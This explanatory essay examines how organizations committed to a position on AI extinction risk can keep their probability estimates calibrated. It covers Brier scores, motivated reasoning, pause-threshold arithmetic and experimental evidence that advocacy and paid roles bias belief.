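# Keeping beliefs calibrated inside organizations committed to an AI risk position

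## What calibration and motivated reasoning mean for an organization

Many organizations working on artificial intelligence (AI) hold a public position on how dangerous it is. Some campaign for a pause in its development because they think it could lead to human extinction. Others build the most capable systems and argue that careful engineering can contain the danger, and still others fund or conduct research on how dangerous AI is. People in the field usually express their view as a risk estimate, the probability that a specified AI catastrophe happens by a specified date. This estimate is informally called "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization.

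Estimates of the extinction risk from AI vary widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, gave it 0.38%. An organization that has built its work on one answer stands to lose if another proves right. A pause campaign would lose its purpose if the risk proved negligible, and a company would struggle to defend its product plans if the risk proved large. The worry is that such a stake distorts what people inside the organization believe without their noticing. Calibration, a concept from the study of forecasting, and motivated reasoning, a concept from psychology, help make this worry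 precise.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single 70% forecast is not enough to judge it, whether or not the event happens.

Suppose a policy nonprofit gives an 80% chance to each of ten events, such as a certain bill passing or a certain company releasing a new model by June, and six of the ten occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the error in these forecasts as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Each of the six events that occurred adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the four that did not adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.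 The score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. If the nonprofit had given each event a 60% chance, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 80% and 60%, and it measures the miscalibration. The remaining 0.24 arises because the nonprofit gave all ten events the same probability, which did not separate the likely ones from the unlikely ones. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) call the ability to separate them "discrimination". A rival might have given 80% to five of the events, of which four occurred, and 40% to the other five, of which two occurred. This rival and someone who gave 60% throughout would both be perfectly calibrated, but the rival would score 0.20 and the other forecaster 0.24. In general, the Brier score equals the uncertainty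 in the questions themselves (0.24 in this example), plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. Merkle and Hartman add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so their scores are twice as large.

But an organization needs far more than ten forecasts to tell overconfidence from bad luck. Even if 80% was the right probability for each of ten unrelated events, six or fewer of them would occur about one time in eight.

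A forecaster can be both very confident and perfectly calibrated, for example by giving 99% to each of a hundred events, of which ninety-nine happen. Staying neutral can make forecasts worse. Someone who answers 50% to every question to avoid offending anyone gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, but if only three in ten of the events occur, answering 30% each time would score 0.21, and lower is better. People can also care about an outcome and still estimate its probability accurately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. An organization may therefore devote itself to preventing a catastrophe it considers 2% likely, because the loss would be so great, without having to claim the probability is 20%.

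### Motivated reasoning

The standard account of motivated reasoning is psychologist Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning toward either goal as motivated, but the term now mostly means the directional kind, in which people steer their reasoning, usually without realizing it, toward a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth.

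Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they can muster the evidence. The bias enters when they search memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion. They do not realize that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, perhaps enough to justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. She also suggested that the wish may only affect which question people ask. Someone who wonders "Is my date nice?" looks for signs of niceness, as people ordinarily do when they test a hypothesis. In the same way, an analyst at a safety nonprofit may ask how a new result could be dangerous while an analyst at an AI company asks how existing safeguards would cope with it, and both may reason carefully from there. Kunda thought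 there was strong evidence that wanting a particular conclusion affects belief, but she was more guarded about the biased memory search, for which most of the evidence was indirect.

A liar knows that what they say is false, while a motivated reasoner believes it. Leaked memos can therefore expose a lying organization, but detecting motivated reasoning requires looking elsewhere, because the organization's private memos will match its press releases.

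Ordinary error is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, critics of the motivational view pointed out that people might reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. A researcher who has spent ten years studying AI failures may find a new failure ominous for that reason alone. Kunda argued that to show motivation caused a conclusion, one has to compare people with opposite goals who look at the same evidence. Experimenters can do this by assigning people to sides. Outside the laboratory, the comparison is seldom clean because people choose their employers partly by what they already think. A high estimate of AI risk at a campaign group, or a low one at a company, therefore doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

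### Whose belief is the organization's belief?

Kunda wrote about individual people, but "this organization believes the risk is high" could mean that its leaders think so, that the typical employee does, that its official text states it, or that its plans make sense only if the risk is high. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) argues against choosing one of these senses as the true one, since each suits a purpose. The view of most members is the right one to report in a summary of opinion. If a regulator wants to fine a company for deceiving the public, the beliefs of its board matter more, because the fine puts pressure on the board through the shareholders. Sometimes a belief explains how an institution acts even though a majority of its members don't hold it.

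An organization's official text is a poor guide on its own to what the organization believes. A review of Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* explains why with the example of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Suppose its board knows that smoking is unsafe but agrees to adopt the position that it is safe. If jointly adopting a position were enough for a group to believe it, the company would believe its own statement and could not be lying, which is absurd. Under Lackey's own test, a group believes something only if a significant share of its "operative members", those whose views settle what the group does, believe it for reasons that don't contradict one another.

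A plan can even rest on an assumption that everyone who approved it rejects. Pettigrew discusses Lackey's example of three directors who must decide whether smoking is safe, meaning that it doesn't cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director thinks it causes exactly one of the three, and each names a different one, so they all think smoking is unsafe. Yet if they vote on each disease separately, a two-to-one majority finds each time that smoking doesn't cause it, and the board concludes that smoking is safe. A team that breaks AI risk into steps (AI surpasses human experts, people lose control of it, nobody manages to intervene) and settles each step by majority vote could likewise plan around a conclusion that none of its members accepts.

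Even the typical view of a staff depends on whether one reports the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the figures from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Five colleagues with estimates of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 50% would have nearly the same median and mean, and their employer could truthfully publish either.

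One can infer little from a single risk estimate made inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the odds of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects estimates from researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Hubinger's figure may reflect considerably more alarm than Amodei's similar range, because it concerns a narrower and worse outcome with a deadline. Neither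 number is an official estimate or the median among Anthropic's staff.

### Four kinds of organization and their interests

The direction in which an organization's interests would bias these beliefs depends on what the organization does. The directions given below are mostly inferred from what each kind of organization needs to survive and grow. Whether those needs actually change beliefs is a separate empirical question.

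A campaign group that wants a pause in AI development gains members, donations and press coverage from alarm, so its interests bias its risk estimates upward. A group that campaigns against AI regulation has the opposite interest. The upward bias has limits, because supporters who think catastrophe is certain have little reason to campaign, and legislators who remember a failed prediction may stop listening to the group.

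Safety research nonprofits need the problem to be real, which also pushes their risk estimates upward. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a social pressure as well, writing that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community. They also suspect that people who worry about existential risk are more inclined to take up forecasting, a selection effect that would bias forecasters' estimates as a group even if every member reasoned honestly. A forecasting nonprofit's reputation for being right does give it a strong incentive to resist these pressures, but only on questions that resolve.

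Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. Their reason is that the logarithmic score, a common alternative to Brier's, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens. But a forecaster torn evenly between 0.1% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.55%, which is her honest probability. Their essay dwells on reasons why estimates might be too high, but selection can also make them too low, for example when people who think the danger is grave decline to work at AI companies and the staff there are less worried as a result.

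Funders have incentives both to overestimate and to underestimate AI risk. A foundation that has already spent heavily on AI safety has an interest in the risk being large and reducible, because otherwise its spending would look wasted. That incentive is probably weaker if the foundation also funds work on pandemics or poverty, since it can move its money more easily. A donor whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies has reason to prefer a lower estimate.

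Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have the most conflicting interests. A low estimate of AI risk helps them sell products, attract investment and avoid regulation. But describing AI as dangerous also suggests that their models are powerful, and it helps them recruit researchers who care about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that one of the main reasons people become AI researchers is that they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who thinks AI is that powerful may reasonably think it is dangerous too. A lab can satisfy most of these interests at once if it believes that AI in general is very risky but that the AI it builds, with its own careful methods, is much less so. Outside readers should therefore look at the gap between those two estimates as well as at the overall number.

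Most businesses eventually correct such beliefs when they see their results. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the video-call company Zoom can tell whether it is on the right track far more easily than the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that runs conferences. The Centre can count the new connections people report at these conferences, but not the good that comes of them. Garfinkel concluded that such nonprofits especially need leaders who doubt themselves.

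### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate in time

Forecasters can't rely on outcomes to correct their estimates of extinction risk. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. The deadline for a forecast may be as late as 2100, and survival until then would provide little evidence about which estimate was better. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and someone who gave it 10% gave survival 90%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

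Narayanan and Kapoor see three obstacles to relying instead on a forecaster's record on other questions: the event resembles nothing in the record, events of this kind are rare, and the horizon is long. To illustrate the problem of rarity, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1%. Being 95% sure that the faithful forecaster would score better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. However, the illustration concerns probabilities below 1%, and much of the disagreement about AI is between figures such as 3% and 50%. A few dozen comparable events would be enough to tell those apart, but such events are missing, so the lack of resemblance to anything in the record is the more serious obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude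 that governments should not base policy on such numbers. Molly Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied that stated probabilities still let people hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress.

The same lack of evidence affects which risks people worry about. Garfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He suggested that a reasonable person who first hears of a possible catastrophe might give it something like a 10% chance, and he guessed that closer study would be reassuring about nine times in ten. People therefore tend to become less worried about risks they can study well, such as climate change, which has tested models and historical data, but stay worried about risks they can't. AI may rank so high among their concerns partly because nobody can study it well enough to be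 reassured.

The worry can still be rational. Suppose that full clarity would lower a 10% estimate to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 91% in the tenth. Those outcomes average 10%, so 10% is the right estimate today, even though the person who holds it will probably look too anxious in hindsight. Garfinkel wrote when the AI systems available for study included programs that had learned to play video games. Researchers have far more to observe now, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* still found in August 2025 that estimates rest mainly on theoretical argument and expert judgment. Under these conditions, people's estimates depend heavily on where they start. Garfinkel had the impression that some people start near 50% and ask for evidence that would bring them down, while others, himself included, start low and ask for arguments that would bring them up.

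In Kunda's view, the main check on motivated reasoning is the need for a justification that a dispassionate observer would accept. When a question is hard to analyse, many conclusions can meet that standard, so an organization's interests can have more influence on its conclusions, whether those interests favour a high estimate of AI risk or a low one.

Nobody can score an extinction estimate, so we have to judge an organization's calibration by its forecasts of nearer events and the quality of the process behind the estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed pairing each distant question with clusters of early indicators that resolve within a few years. It also proposed having teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median answers, which gives feedback within days, though two teams with the same bias could predict each other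 perfectly. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and views on long-run risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). A good near-term record can show that an organization's forecasting habits are sound, but not that its extinction estimate is accurate.

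An outsider can immediately check whether the organization states the outcome and period its estimate covers, the assumptions behind it, and whether it wrote down beforehand what would change the estimate. They can also check whether the estimate has ever moved in the direction that hurts the organization.

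## Committing to a goal without committing to a risk estimate

How much an organization could lose by revising its risk estimate depends on what it has committed to. It may have committed to a goal, such as avoiding an AI catastrophe, a policy, such as a pause, regulation or careful building, or a factual claim, such as "the risk is 20%". People can share one of these without sharing the others. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed it.

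### Which commitment conflicts with calibration

An organization can commit to preventing human extinction whatever probability it assigns to that outcome, as long as the probability is above zero. But if the goal includes a comparison between risks, the organization is also committing to a claim about their relative size. For example, a foundation whose mission is to "fight the greatest threat to humanity", and which has decided that the threat is AI, is assuming that AI is a greater threat than pandemics or nuclear war, and that could be wrong. Caring about a goal can also bias the search for evidence, as Kunda described, but people can guard against that bias without giving up the goal.

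A policy isn't true or false, but the case for it depends partly on facts. A pause in AI development makes sense only if the risk is large enough, pausing reduces it, and the downsides are acceptable. Because an organization either supports a pause or doesn't, a range of risk estimates leads to the same choice, and the organization can revise its estimate freely within that range. The policy conflicts with calibration only if the organization would keep it whatever the estimate became.

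Committing to a factual claim conflicts directly with staying calibrated. A calibrated estimate changes with the evidence, so an organization committed to 20% must either ignore new evidence that points to a different number or break its commitment. Not every published estimate is a commitment. An organization that writes "Our estimate in December 2026 is 20%" can publish a different number the next year. But the estimate has become a commitment if a staff member would lose standing by saying 5%.

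PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful general AI systems. It discusses the drawbacks of this policy in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It accepts that the risks must be balanced against the costs of pausing, and considers the chance of catastrophe "already large enough to warrant a pause". This commits the group only to an estimate above some unstated threshold, which leaves more room for different estimates than a more specific claim would.

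### The threshold for a pause

Suppose that a pause costs the world 1 unit, that a catastrophe costs 100, and that a pause halves the risk. If the risk is 20%, the pause brings it down to 10%. Ten percentage points of a loss of 100 are worth 10 units, so the pause is a bargain. At 5% it saves 2.5 units, which is still more than it costs. At 1% it saves only half a unit and is no longer worth it. The two sides balance at 2%, where halving the risk saves exactly 1 unit. In general, a pause pays if

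risk × fraction of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the pause,

and the threshold is the cost divided by the product of the loss and the fraction removed.

A campaign group whose risk estimate falls from 20% to 5% can therefore announce the change and keep campaigning for the same demands. If the estimate falls to 1%, the group can't keep those demands unless it also finds that a pause would have smaller downsides or be more effective than it had thought.

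This formula uses the risk if nobody pauses, which people often don't report. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that its founder Joep Meindertsma's 60% chance of avoiding doom "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Meindertsma's 40% risk is therefore an average over futures with and without a pause, and the risk without one must be higher. Someone who reports the average will lower it when they become more hopeful about a treaty, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

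### Whether the policy works

If the pause removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. The table shows how much a pause saves in each case, for comparison with its cost of 1.

| Risk without a pause | Saved if a pause halves the risk | Saved if a pause removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The group that went from 20% to 5% would now have to drop its policy. An error in the fraction of risk removed matters as much as an equally large error in the risk estimate, because the formula multiplies the two, yet the risk estimate gets most of the attention. Lukas Gloor (2024) complained about this in *AI pause can be the best course of action*. Gloor put the risk of ruin at 70% but argued that a five-year pause would be clearly good even if it only cut the risk from 5% to 4%, and that the key question was whether pausing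 reduces the risk at all. But that cut removes a fifth of the risk, and if a catastrophe were 100 times as bad as five years' delay, the pause would only break even. Gloor must think a catastrophe is much worse than that, which is easy to believe of extinction but harder to believe of some of the milder outcomes that people also call doom.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about pausing its development. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help or hurt. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose proposals include a halt lasting decades, concedes that a pause of about five years could substantially reduce the risk and still not be enough.

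How much a delay reduces risk depends on what researchers do with the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among paying customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If the lab in the scenario develops stronger models at full speed, there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If it first devotes all its computing power to safety and only then follows the usual path to stronger models, the chance can fall to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But this result depends on safety research being productive. The scenario also caps the risk in any month and limits the delay to a year so that a rival can't catch up. No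 policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario's central assumption. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk.

Weak safety research would also make catastrophe more likely. The people with the highest risk estimates may therefore have the most reason to doubt that a short pause would help.

A pause could even increase the risk. Holden Karnofsky warned in *We're Not Ready* that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a temporary ban on large training runs, progress afterward might be much faster than if nobody had paused. PauseAI quotes a calculation by Nora Belrose that if hardware price-performance doubles every two and a half years, it will be sixteen times better after ten. PauseAI proposes extending the pause to relevant hardware research, which may well remove the danger but also makes the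 pause more expensive. Suppose an organization thinks a pause is equally likely to halve the risk or raise it by a quarter. On average, the pause then reduces the risk by an eighth, and the threshold is 8%.

Timing complicates the calculation further, because the alternative to pausing now may be pausing later. A commenter replied to Gloor that even at an overall risk of 5% it would be better to wait until danger was imminent, since campaigning against several models that turned out to be harmless could discredit the idea of a pause before one was needed. An organization then has to compare an early pause with a late one, which requires a view on how much danger builds up in between.

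No one can observe how much risk a pause removed, just as no one can score an extinction estimate. But a campaign group could forecast parts of the question that can be checked, such as whether a second country will join an agreement, whether inspectors would detect a hidden training run in a trial, or whether a safety team given six more months will reach its stated target.

### The same arithmetic for a company that builds

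Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". In a passage that Lawfare quoted, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The bet too combines a goal with a policy and some factual claims.

Suppose the benefits of a lab's products are worth 1 unit, a catastrophe again does 100 units of harm, and the lab's presence increases the risk by a tenth because it makes its competitors hurry. If the risk without the lab is 5%, its presence adds half a percentage point, or 0.5 units of expected harm, so building is worth it. At 20%, it adds two points, or 2 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit. The threshold is 10%, as it was for the weak pause, but here the lab should build below it and stop above it.

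If the lab's presence reduces the risk by a tenth, building is worthwhile whether the risk is 5%, 20% or 90%, and the case for it gets stronger as the risk rises. A lab that believes it makes the outcome safer will therefore never see a risk estimate as a reason to stop. Its executives can be candid about a frightening p(doom) without having to change their policy. Outsiders need to examine the claim that the lab lowers the risk, which is also the belief its business most depends on.

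One part of the belief is that competitors would carry on even if the lab paused. In its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it similarly argued that a pause by a single lab would only change who leads, and that a credible pause would need several labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. This is a reason against pausing alone, but it doesn't show that the lab's own releases leave the speed of the race unchanged.

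Another part of the case is that a lab's caution makes a difference. Anthropic can point to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Joseph Miller, a PauseAI supporter, doubted that such efforts go far enough to matter. In his view, if alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, is very hard, Anthropic's systems are as likely to kill everyone as any other lab's. It is unknown how productive safety research will be, and if it is unproductive, a careful lab and a short pause would both achieve little.

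### Can campaigners name a number?

In 2024 Miller published a case for joining PauseAI's protests, and a reader asked how low the risk would have to be for unpausing AI to be acceptable. Miller answered that, given the benefits, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be acceptable for each new OpenAI GPT model. Miller guessed that GPT-5's risk was roughly the same, and so thought it would have been fine to release it and pause afterwards. Miller would accept a higher risk if there were a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics and other dangers.

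Another participant, asked the question in reverse, would have accepted a pause if the chance of doom exceeded one in three, but thought the benefit of pausing mattered more than the level of risk. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, though one is about a single model and the other about AI as a whole. The gap needn't reflect a disagreement about the danger. If stopping a model removes all the risk it poses, Miller's figure implies that extinction is 10,000 times as bad as going without the model. If a catastrophe is only 100 times as bad as a pause, a threshold of one in three is right for someone who expects the pause to remove 3% of the risk.

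So supporters of a pause can name a threshold, which lets others dispute the assumptions behind it. But Miller spoke as an individual. PauseAI as a group can hardly conclude that a pause is a mistake, because the policy is in its name and is what its members joined for and its donors funded. One supporter in the discussion saw the name as an advantage, because a specific demand is harder to distort than a vague one such as environmental justice. Another said that people can simply withdraw their support when conditions change. A critic replied that political movements have a great deal of inertia, which is probably true of the organization even if its members can withdraw easily.

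Such a group can write down when its policy should end. PauseAI has done this in part. The PauseAI (2024) proposal would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, and never if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable. This covers the case where researchers make AI safe, but not the possibility that the risk was small all along or that a pause would backfire. A guarantee is also a far stricter standard than Miller's 1 in 10,000, and it fits poorly with the group's own view that risks and costs have to be balanced. A charity named after a broader goal could change its policy more easily. A neutral name doesn't give a company the same advantage, since a lab that has raised billions to build AI is tied to building it by that funding.

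### Moving the threshold

An organization can also keep its policy when its risk estimate changes by quietly changing its threshold for acceptable risk. This is hard to detect from outside. In Miller's reply, the acceptable risk and the guess for the next model were the same number, so readers couldn't tell whether Miller had fitted one to the other. Another participant put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1%, a hundred times Miller's limit.

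Anthropic's 2023 policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor describes a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic publicly dropped the pledge in February 2026. Explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In unclear cases the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It also cited slow government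 action and requirements that no company could meet alone.

In terms of the formula, the last two reasons concern what a pause by one company achieves, and a company can legitimately change its mind about that. The political climate did change after 2023. But competition was no surprise. Semafor repeats an executive's remark that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which would have applied just as well when the company made the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the loss of hard commitments but thought it more honest to break them officially now than silently later.

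An organization can still move a threshold it has published, but others can see the move, and they can judge it better if the organization has also published the cost, loss and effect it assumed. If a group raises its estimate of a pause's effectiveness in the same month that its risk estimate falls, others can ask it to explain why. A threshold is also more useful when the risk estimate is far from it. A group that estimates the risk at 20% and has a threshold of 2% can argue openly about whether the right estimate is 10%, but if its estimate were 2.5%, every small revision would put its policy in question.

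### Refusing the gamble altogether

Some people reject calculations of whether the risk is worth taking, and hold that nobody may impose a risk of extinction on others without their consent. PauseAI makes a similar argument when it invites readers to join "However high your p(doom) is", because companies shouldn't gamble with everyone's future. This position helps calibration, because a group that objects to the gamble itself has less reason to exaggerate the odds and can lower its estimate a long way without abandoning its case.

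The odds still matter, because almost any activity carries some tiny chance of disaster, and a rule against imposing any risk would forbid nearly everything. Miller accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000. A reader multiplied that by eight billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths and called the position "wild". Both were arguing about how small a risk has to be to be acceptable. PauseAI's *FAQ* compares AI to an aeroplane whose engineers give it a 14% chance of crashing, and asks whether the reader would board. The comparison persuades because 14% is so high for a flight. It would still persuade at 5%, the median from the same survey as PauseAI's 14% mean, but not at the risk of an ordinary flight.

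A principle against imposing risk also doesn't settle which policy to support. If one country paused AI development and a less careful developer elsewhere took over, people would face the same risk or a greater one. So a campaigner who cares only about consent still needs to know whether the pause would work.

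## How arguing for a side, or being paid by one, changes belief

An organization committed to a policy needs people to write its reports, answer its critics and speak to journalists in support of that policy, usually for a salary. If this work changes what they believe, the organization's risk estimate can drift without anyone asking for a different number. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their clients, but as Spamann (2024) explains, lawyers also choose which side to work for, much as people choose their employers. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that assign sides at random.

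### Debaters who didn't choose their side

At debating tournaments, the organizers announce a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, randomly assign each team a side and give the teams fifteen minutes to prepare. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments.

Just before each debate, the debaters gave the probability that a factual statement was true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. One was that more than 35% of Britons polled in 2018 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the Brier score of the answer, so debaters had the best chance of winning if they reported their honest beliefs.

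Before anyone at the tournament knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case. They also differed by 6 points on how likely the teams defending the motion in other rooms were to win, a question about the strength of the case rather than the debater's own skill. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The side debaters had prepared made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities, one of which was connected to the motion.

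Hearing the other side for an hour changed little. The gap on facts narrowed by about 2 points and the gap in confidence grew by about 1, but both changes could have been chance. The debaters had listened, since they could now name 25% more arguments for their opponents. At the two online tournaments, four-fifths of the gap on facts remained the next day, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The gap on facts was only 4 points among more experienced debaters, compared with 10 among the less experienced, but both groups were equally biased about the strength of the case. The adjudicators, most of them seasoned debaters, predicted the bias and even overestimated it on facts, so a community can evidently know about this bias and still have it.

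The bias was much smaller than in the laboratory. The average effect across seven earlier experiments that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed was almost five times theirs, perhaps because experimenters picked divisive topics or journals preferred striking results. The online debaters' chances of winning the prize correspond to a Brier score of about 0.35 (lower is better), compared with 0.31 for the adjudicators, who had no side to defend. Taking a side therefore worsened the score by about 0.04. Overconfidence did more damage, since even the adjudicators scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Years of advocacy may well shift beliefs further than fifteen minutes of preparation, but Schwardmann and colleagues could not test that.

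### One lawsuit, read from two sides

In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages and knew that a judge had ruled on the same material. They guessed the judge's award, with money or course credit for a close answer, and then tried to settle in pairs. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000.

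Before they guessed, some of the pairs were warned that people in a dispute tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and were asked to list theirs. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. The whole experiment had 49 pairs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. In the researchers' earlier work, a warning alone had no effect, because people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves.

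An earlier experiment in 1995 used the same lawsuit but varied when students learned which side they were on. The two sides' predictions of the award were further apart when students knew their side before reading the file than when they found out afterwards. The difference was 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in an exact replication, according to Schwardmann and colleagues. All of these students had a side to defend by the time they negotiated, so a good part of the bias must arise while people read. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attributed it to selective evaluation of information. This suggests that an analyst at an AI organization who knows what the employer hopes to find in a new safety evaluation before reading it may not be able to assess it neutrally later.

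### Working for a client

Auditors are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially while the company pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules didn't settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The cases were hypothetical, and approving accounts isn't quite the same as believing they are accurate.

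A further experiment came closer to measuring belief. The researchers put 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same file about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers valued the company in a report that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if they came close to the value set by a panel of finance professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' value.

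Some advisers received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between these groups, though with 56 advisers they could easily have missed a moderate one. In a repeat where every adviser received a flat fee, the two sides were still $5 million apart. A fixed salary therefore doesn't make an analyst neutral, because knowing what the client wants seems to be enough to bias their judgment.

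Standardized methods don't reliably prevent the bias. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders with two well-established risk scales. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores, on average, than those who believed they were working for the defence. The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations, according to *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). If the scores follow a bell curve, a prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a defence expert would in about 73% of random pairings. Some experts may have favoured their client on purpose, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals often don't realize how far a conflict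 of interest has compromised them.

### What sponsorship does to published research

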